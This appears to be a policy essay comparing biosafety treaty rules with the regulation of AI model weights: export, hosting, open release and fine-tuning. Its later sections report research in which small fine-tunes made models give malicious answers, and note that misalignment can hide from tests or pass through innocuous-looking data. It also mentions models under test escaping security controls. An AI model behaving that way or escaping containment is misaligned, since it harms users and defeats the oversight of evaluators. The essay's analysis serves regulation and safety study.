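Two government bodies have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber abilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated attack, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the attack result as weaker evidence because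 it has fewer tests of that kind. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability of the best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
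| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the cyber gap is closing. AISI's 2026 figure is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured for models published between January and September 2025. But in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded, and AISI warns that open-weight models may not match them on the same schedule. Epoch's longer October estimate is consistent with that warning, though Epoch used different tests. In joint testing by AISI and CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

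All the estimates in the table are shorter than the 270 days the Protocol allows for a decision. A government that took that long to assess a closed model could find the weights of a similarly capable model online before it finished.

### Whether safeguards survive release

AISI points out that monitoring, filters and account bans all require control over access, so a developer cannot apply them to everyone once the weights are public. The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which anyone with the weights can often undo easily.

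CAISI tested an unmodified copy of GLM-5.2. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten tasks to develop a working attack when no malicious purpose was stated. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, because they cover only misuse by asking. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models, and The Decoder reports the same of Kimi K3.

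The nearest biological equivalent to refusal training is sterility, which a buyer of sterile fish cannot reverse. A technically skilled user, however, can restore what a developer has trained a model to withhold, so an assessor deciding whether a country should accept published weights should judge what the model can do without its safeguards.

Developers can also leave a dangerous ability out of the published version. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba went further and introduced its latest flagship model without publishing the weights. An ability that a model never acquired is harder to restore than one it was trained not to use, but outsiders can't easily tell which is the case.

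### The case for publishing

People who defend open release usually argue that its benefits outweigh its risks. AISI, which calls the risk of publishing dangerous models irreversible, also lists several benefits. An organisation can run an open-weight model without sending its data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including work by one of AISI's own teams, requires access to the weights.

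Local control matters most to countries that cannot build such models themselves. An article in Just Security argues that most governments and universities will never be able to build them and will instead adapt open models to local languages and laws. For a ministry in Malawi, the alternative may be a foreign service that can raise its prices or shut off access. Anthropic's foreign customers lost access in June 2026.

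Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer a published model, so competition also pushes prices down towards the cost of computing. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far, but an attacker can afford many attempts at that price.

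Whether open weights help defenders more than attackers is disputed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that a criminal group can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Epoch's later work supports Papadatos's point, because GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

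These arguments make a good case for publishing most models, but a weaker one for exempting the most capable from tests before release. A hospital or university would lose little if testing delayed a model by a month. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but says open-weight developers should have the same duties to reduce risk as other developers. The Manhattan Institute wants American companies to publish more models, but only after each one passes an independent risk evaluation. The White House's voluntary reviews of advanced models reportedly do not cover open ones.

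The Protocol would need a change to take the benefits into account properly, because its risk assessment has no step for weighing what a country would gain.

### Hosted weights as contained use

A developer can also send weights abroad without publishing them. Suppose an American company places a model in a data centre near Nairobi so that Kenyan customers get faster answers and their data stays in the country. The weights have crossed a border, and anyone who copies them can run the model. But the weights are supposed to stay inside the building, much like the modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso's insectary.

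A model hosted in a Kenyan data centre also fits the definition of contained use better than an API on American servers, because Kenya has authority over the building. It can send inspectors, require records of who has entered, and order the operator to shut the model down. If Kenya followed the Protocol's approach, the company would not need consent to bring in the weights as long as the data centre met Kenyan standards.

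Those standards could draw on *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. It proposes five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop.

| RAND level | Attackers that the security should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states' cyber units |
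| 5 | Those units' top-priority operations |

The EU assigns micro-organisms to four containment classes according to how dangerous they are. A regulator that adopted RAND's levels would still have to decide which models need which level, because the levels are defined by the kind of thief they are meant to stop. Some companies have made that decision for their own models. In 2025 Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended levels ranging from 2, for models that could give significant help with weapons or cyberattacks, to 4, for models that could automate AI research. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a standard roughly equivalent to RAND's level 3, meant to stop criminals and most other attackers, but not states that target the company with their most sophisticated methods.

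Unlike the EU's rules for laboratories, the companies' commitments include no official check, and the companies can revise them. A host country could add such a check by requiring an inspection before the weights arrive.

A barrier can also fail without theft. Ding and Anderson mention that in 2026 American developers reported incidents in which models under test got past security controls and reached outside systems. A data centre therefore has to limit what the running model can reach as well as who can reach the weights, just as an insectary needs a screen over the vent as well as a lock on the door.

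The Protocol's definition of contained use, which allows for an occasional escape, may be too lenient for weights, because a single stolen copy gives the thief the whole model, whereas a single escaped mosquito usually dies. Hosting the weights at more sites also raises the risk. If a company keeps them in 20 data centres, each with a 1% chance of theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 18%.

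When an organism escapes from a laboratory, the surrounding country usually suffers first, so it has good reason to set strict standards. A country that hosts AI weights may have less reason, because a thief who copies them in Nairobi can use them against a bank in Brazil. Kenya might reasonably care more about the privacy of its citizens' data than about a theft that would mostly harm others, and a country competing for data centres might deliberately set a low standard. This makes it harder to justify leaving the standards to the importing country alone, as the Protocol does for contained use. A common minimum security standard, to which the host country could add its own conditions, would suit hosted weights better.

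If the American company keeps control of the servers, it can delete the weights, but if a Kenyan customer holds them, withdrawal depends on the customer, who could also publish them with a single upload. Like the release of the mosquitoes in Burkina Faso, publication would be a later step that AIA does not cover, so Kenya would need a law that treats publishing hosted weights as a new activity requiring its own permit.

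### Weights in transit

The weights may pass through countries where nobody intends to use them on their way to Nairobi. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second, and it normally travels in small encrypted pieces. Network equipment along the route handles each piece for a fraction of a second and cannot run the model. A fault on the line therefore does not leave a working model in a transit country, whereas a lorry crossing Mozambique can spill maize there.

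Caching, where a network company keeps copies of a file on servers close to users, looks more like storing grain in a port. If the weights are already public, a cached copy in Mozambique gives people there only what they could download elsewhere. If the weights are unpublished, the comparison depends on who can decrypt them. An encrypted copy is close to a sealed container as long as the developer keeps the key. A copy that the local operator can decrypt amounts to hosted weights, even if it is stored only briefly, and should meet the same security standards.

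American export law has made a similar distinction since 2016. Sending or storing unclassified technology with end-to-end encryption does not count as an export if the sender meets certain technical conditions and does not deliberately store it in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo. Data passing through a country on the internet does not count as stored there.

Transit therefore matters little in practice. The main exception is a copy left behind by mistake, for example in a contractor's backup. A duty to notify every country on the route would be almost impossible to follow, since the sender often does not know the route.

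### The American rule of January 2025

The US government came close to controlling exports of model weights in 2025. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 13 January, and most of its compliance duties were due to start on 15 May. The rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

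Under the rule, a company needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes an exception for organisations headquartered in certain allied countries, or whose ultimate parent company was, so a British cloud company could have qualified but a Kenyan one could not. The exporting country therefore decided which hosts to trust, whereas the Protocol leaves that decision to the importing country.

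According to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025), the framework aims to spread the benefits of advanced AI while protecting national security and foreign policy interests. Published weights remained uncontrolled because, as BIS put it in a passage quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, the economic and social benefits of allowing publication without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". American export law also has a general exception for published software, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects with the constitutional protection of free access to information.

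*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that this and other exemptions made the rule largely symbolic. The exemption was odd, because a company that could not send its weights to one customer in Kenya could lawfully have given them to everyone in the world. In the Protocol's terms, the rule regulated contained use and exempted release. But few companies would give away their most valuable product to avoid applying for a licence. The agency's use of the word "currently" also left it room to reconsider the exemption if published models became more dangerous.

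The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) claimed that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation. Steptoe also cites damage to diplomatic relations as a reason. The rule also restricted exports of advanced chips to most of the world, so neither objection was specifically about weights.

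The June 2026 order to Anthropic had to rely on other powers, and it covered foreign use of the models as well as the weights. Rozenshtein thinks export control fits weights most clearly because they are the technology itself, whereas it is far from clear that using a model remotely is an export. This is consistent with the first of the four tests applied to API access, which is whether something that people can copy and run crosses the border.

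### The EU's open-source exemptions

The EU AI Act regulates models in the market that receives them. Since August 2025, developers anywhere in the world that place a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use, is exempt from the first two duties. If it is based outside the EU, it does not have to appoint a representative there either. The licence must allow people to use, change and redistribute the model, so weights available only for research do not qualify.

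The Act's recitals, which explain its reasons, present open-source models as contributing to research, innovation and economic growth. They also treat publication as a form of transparency that makes some of the paperwork unnecessary. But people can learn little about the training data from a model's weights, so the Act keeps the duties on copyright and training data.

These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, which could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can designate other models individually. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, although that protection has little effect once anyone can download the model. According to the recitals, early notice is especially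 important for models that a developer plans to publish, because it may be harder to comply after release.

| | American rule of January 2025 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose law applies | The exporting country's | The receiving market's |
| Closed weights | Licence needed above 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions | Documentation duties, and further duties for systemic risk |
| Published weights | No control | Fewer documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk |
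| Main reason for the exemption | Benefits outweighed the risks at the time | Innovation, and the transparency that publication provides |

The EU's approach is closer to what the comparison with seed would suggest, because the most capable models face scrutiny even when their weights are published. Its weakness is that it uses training compute to measure capability. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, below the EU threshold. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵, above it. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's index and GPT-4 scores 126. Kimi K2.5, though more capable, would keep the exemption unless the Commission designated it individually.

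China has proposed export controls that could apply to weights a developer intends to publish. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the October 2026 draft covers models that meet thresholds including 10²⁶ operations, two trillion parameters or a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. API access would remain unrestricted, and weights that are already public would reportedly be exempt.

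*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) finds two aims in a July speech by Xi Jinping, openness on the one hand and security and control on the other. The draft fits both. The draft may restrict publication very little, because the commerce ministry has promised to clear open-source technology immediately once a developer files an application. Filing would notify Beijing of a release, but not the other governments whose residents will download the model.

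## Fine-tuning: when a changed model needs a new decision

People who download a model often change it before they use it. A hospital in Kenya might train a published model further on a few thousand of its own case notes so that it answers as the hospital's doctors would. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes the model's weights. If the Kenyan government had approved the original model, it would have to decide whether that approval also covers the hospital's version.

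The Protocol leaves a similar question open for organisms. Advance informed agreement applies to the first movement of a particular living modified organism, so a country that has approved a modified maize need not decide again when more of it arrives. But the treaty does not specify how much an organism can change before it counts as a different one.

### What makes an organism new

Mackenzie and colleagues call a combination of genetic material novel if it was unknown when first produced, so even a single changed nucleotide can count. By that logic, a company that edits one nucleotide in an approved maize has made a new LMO, and the first shipment of its seed would need a new decision.

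Conventional breeding is harder to classify, because offspring that inherit the modified genes are still LMOs but not obviously new ones. Seed companies routinely cross a modified maize with local varieties to get the same trait in plants that suit different climates. If every variety counted as a new LMO, a company with thirty varieties would need thirty decisions. Regulators generally avoid this by approving the particular insertion of DNA (the "transformation event") and letting one decision cover every variety that carries it.

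### Stacked crops

That solution works less well when a breeder combines two events. Suppose a country has approved one maize that kills insects and another that tolerates a weedkiller. A breeder crosses them, and some of the offspring have both traits. Plant breeders call the result a stacked crop.

A seed company could argue that the stacked crop needs no new decision, because officials have already assessed both insertions and only traditional breeding brought them together. An importing government could reply that no plant with both traits has ever entered the country. Two insecticidal proteins might also harm other insects more together than either does alone. The Protocol's text supports both arguments, and national regulators have reached different answers.

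The EU treats a stack as a separate organism that needs its own authorisation. The applicant can rely on the assessments of the parent plants, but must also examine whether the inserted DNA is still intact, whether the genes are as active as before, and whether the traits interact. Kernels harvested from a stacked hybrid may inherit only some of its events, so an import application normally covers the smaller combinations too. Four events can form eleven combinations of two or more, including the full stack.

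In the United States, whether a cross between approved plants needs a new decision depends on the trait. The Department of Agriculture does not normally review a cross between plants it has already cleared. But the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates insect-killing traits as pesticides, requires a new registration for a plant that combines two of them.

Canada instead requires a developer to notify the Canadian Food Inspection Agency at least 60 days before releasing a stack of authorised plants, and the agency can demand data if it expects the traits to interact. This costs much less than the EU's procedure, but officials have to recognise a possible interaction from what they already know about the parent plants.

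### The importer's right to look again

An importing country can require a risk assessment for later imports without first deciding whether a stack is a new organism. Article 12(4), in the text from the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, lets it do so "at its discretion".

Mackenzie and colleagues suggest three situations in which a government might do so: a change in the intended use, a change in the receiving environment, or a rise in volume that makes harm more likely. The negotiators discussed listing such situations in the article but did not, so a government can have other reasons. A government also doesn't need to have reserved the right when it approved the first shipment.

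The article does not specify whether the later shipments must wait for the assessment, or how long the assessment may take. It is also of little use to a government that does not know the organism has changed.

### Where the fine-tuning takes place

A customer can fine-tune some closed models without holding the weights. The customer uploads examples of the answers it wants, the provider trains a private version on its own servers, and the customer uses that version through the API. The provider can inspect the examples, test the new version and shut it down. If the customer downloads published weights instead, it can fine-tune the model on its own computers, and the original developer may never find out.

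Advance informed agreement (AIA) applies to movements across borders, so it is a poor fit for fine-tuning, whether a company does it on foreign servers or on a downloaded copy. When a Kenyan company fine-tunes a model on American servers, it sends training examples abroad and receives the model's answers, but no weights enter Kenya. When a Kenyan hospital fine-tunes a downloaded model, the original weights have crossed the border but the new ones have not. Like the mosquitoes that Target Malaria bred and released in Burkina Faso, the hospital's version was made in the country where it is used. It would cross a border only if the hospital sent it abroad or published it.

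It is easier to check whether two models are identical than whether two sacks of maize are. A computer can reduce each file of weights to a short digital fingerprint, and an official can compare the two in seconds. But changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. So does rounding all the weights to fit the model on cheaper hardware, which usually makes little difference to its answers. A government that required a new decision for every new fingerprint would have to assess a great many nearly identical models.

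### The European one-third line

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, usually the company that developed the model and put it on the market. It does not specify how much someone must change another company's model to become a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, propose an answer.

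According to the European Commission (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If the original model took 10²⁵ operations to train, the line is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If the hospital's fine-tuning takes 10²⁰ operations, it uses 0.001% of the original compute, and the hospital would have to repeat it about 33,000 times to reach the line.

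The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model takes more computing than training a small one on the same data. A fixed number of operations would therefore cover modifiers of large models after they had trained on less data. The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to involve a lot of new data, and to change a systemic-risk model in ways that its original provider could not reasonably foresee.

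If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original took and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. For a model without systemic risk that took 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a modifier who knows the figure can use about fifty times as much compute before crossing the threshold as one who does not. Developers who want others to build on their models therefore have a reason to publish how much compute they used.

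A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also meet the extra duties for such models.

The line does not apply to the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that later fine-tuning by that provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The provider's existing duties, which include keeping its documentation up to date, partly cover this gap. For fine-tuning through an API, the Commission decides case by case who the modifier is, and notes that control of the weights may be an important factor. A private version that a customer fine-tunes on OpenAI's servers might therefore count as OpenAI's own modification.

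The guidelines are not legally binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently make the modifier a provider, and says its approach may change as the technology and the market develop.

### Small fine-tunes with wide effects

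Earlier work cited in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) shows that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the examples are harmless. A compute threshold for requiring a new decision makes sense if small amounts of training cause small changes, but this work gives reason to doubt that they do.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security weakness. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. A version trained on secure code did not give such answers. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

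The share of misaligned answers depended on the questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, it was about 20% on eight questions that the original team had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better estimate, but it is still a lot for a model that thousands of people might use.

OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect and found it in other fields. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. In every subject, the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment and the correct ones did not. A copy trained on incorrect answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money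 quickly.

These datasets were artificial and consistently wrong, which a hospital's case notes should not be. When Wang and colleagues used human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The experiments therefore show that a small fine-tune can cause broad misalignment, but they are weaker evidence of how often ordinary fine-tuning does.

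Schreiber and Goldstein tested how widespread the effect is. They trained GPT-4o and twelve open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They trained each open model on 5,400 examples over 43 steps and ran the experiment twice. They then had each model complete 240 sentences, three times each, and used another AI model to score the answers from 0 to 10.

GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the twelve open models did so in both runs, and three others did in one. The two that did so in both, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were among the largest, with more than 200 billion weights each. In the two runs, DeepSeek's average score was 3.1 and 4.4 points lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. When completing a sentence that began with a friend's betrayal, the version trained on secure code chose to "end the friendship", while the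 version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that all four models it covers had lower alignment scores after fine-tuning on the same kind of insecure code. The four were large models, so this is consistent with the finding of two in twelve. Two of them were OpenAI models fine-tuned through the company's API, so keeping the weights on the provider's servers did not prevent the change.

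These experiments used very little training. If each of the 5,400 examples was 500 tokens long, a model would have been trained on 2.7 million tokens. The original training of a large model might use 15 trillion. On those assumptions, the fine-tuning used about 0.00002% of the original compute.

A more basic problem is that the secure and insecure versions used the same amount of training, so no compute threshold could have separated them, even though only the insecure one became dangerous.

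The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Several studies it covers traced the misalignment to a single direction in the model's internal activity, which researchers could strengthen or weaken. A little training can shift the model in that direction and change its answers on many subjects, much as changing one nucleotide in the right gene can affect a whole plant.

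The change is also fairly easy to avoid or reverse. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs where an open model became misaligned, stopping training early would have prevented this while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment from one model with just 200 harmless examples. A careful developer can use these findings, but only if it knows to check for misalignment.

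### Three possible triggers

A government could judge whether a changed model needs a new decision by the compute used, the model's measured behaviour or its intended use.

| Trigger | Main cost | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above a set share of the original | Very low, since the modifier usually knows the figure | Large retraining, harmful or not | Small fine-tunes with wide effects |
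| Measured change in behaviour | Tests before and after each modification | Harmful changes of any size, if the tests reveal them | Behaviour that appears only in untested situations |
| Change of intended use | Low, if the user declares it honestly | An old model in a riskier job, even with no new training | Changed behaviour in the same job, and undeclared uses |

Compute is the easiest of these to administer. Developers can work out before modifying a model whether they will exceed the threshold, and most small developers never have to contact a regulator. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* points out that people who modify models can add capabilities or weaken safety features, but that they are so numerous and diverse that direct duties on all of them would be expensive.

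To cover the insecure-code experiments, the Commission would have to set the threshold almost two million times lower, and it would then also cover the hospital and nearly everyone else. The one-third threshold is reasonable for deciding who must write new documentation and summarise new training data. For models with systemic risk, the Commission also treats it as a sign of whether a model has become more dangerous, which is much harder to defend.

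Testing behaviour comes closest to the Protocol's own method, since assessors under Annex III compare a modified organism with its unmodified parent. A basic test need not be expensive. Schreiber and Goldstein collected 720 answers from each model. But if a model misbehaves in only one answer in a thousand, a test of that size would miss it about half the time. The scoring is also imperfect, because their two AI judges agreed only moderately.

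Ordinary tests can miss some changes. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned partly on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when the question came with text resembling a programming task. An official who asked only plain questions would underestimate the problem. Inspecting the training data may not help either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers, removed those with sinister associations such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too, though an inspector would have seen only numbers.

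Examining a model's internals may eventually make testing more reliable. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature that distinguished the misaligned models from the others, sometimes before their behavioural tests did. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict a fine-tuned model's scores on particular questions from its internal activity before fine-tuning. Both methods require access to the weights, which a foreign government would not normally have for a closed model.

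A change in intended use is the trigger that would have been most familiar to the Protocol's negotiators. EU law already uses it for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone whose modification makes a system high-risk may become its new provider. For example, a company might turn a writing assistant into a tool that ranks job applicants. If it did so without fine-tuning, neither a compute threshold nor a comparison of the weights would reveal the change.

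But CERRE also notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose AI can be hard to discern. A hospital that introduces a model for writing letters may find doctors asking it about diagnoses, just as a farmer may plant maize that a mill bought for grinding. The model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code was still a coding assistant afterwards, so nobody would have had a new use to declare.

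A government should combine testing with declared use, and choose who tests according to where the fine-tuning happens. A provider that fine-tunes models for customers can run the same tests on every private version before switching it on, including questions that resemble the training data. The provider can spread the cost over all its customers, and a government can make the testing a condition of selling the service in its country.

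Nobody can impose such a check on everyone who downloads published weights, but a government can require it of organisations it already supervises, such as hospitals and banks, when they fine-tune a model or put it to a riskier use. For everyone else, the assessment has to happen before the weights are published, and it should cover fine-tuned versions as well as the version the developer plans to release.
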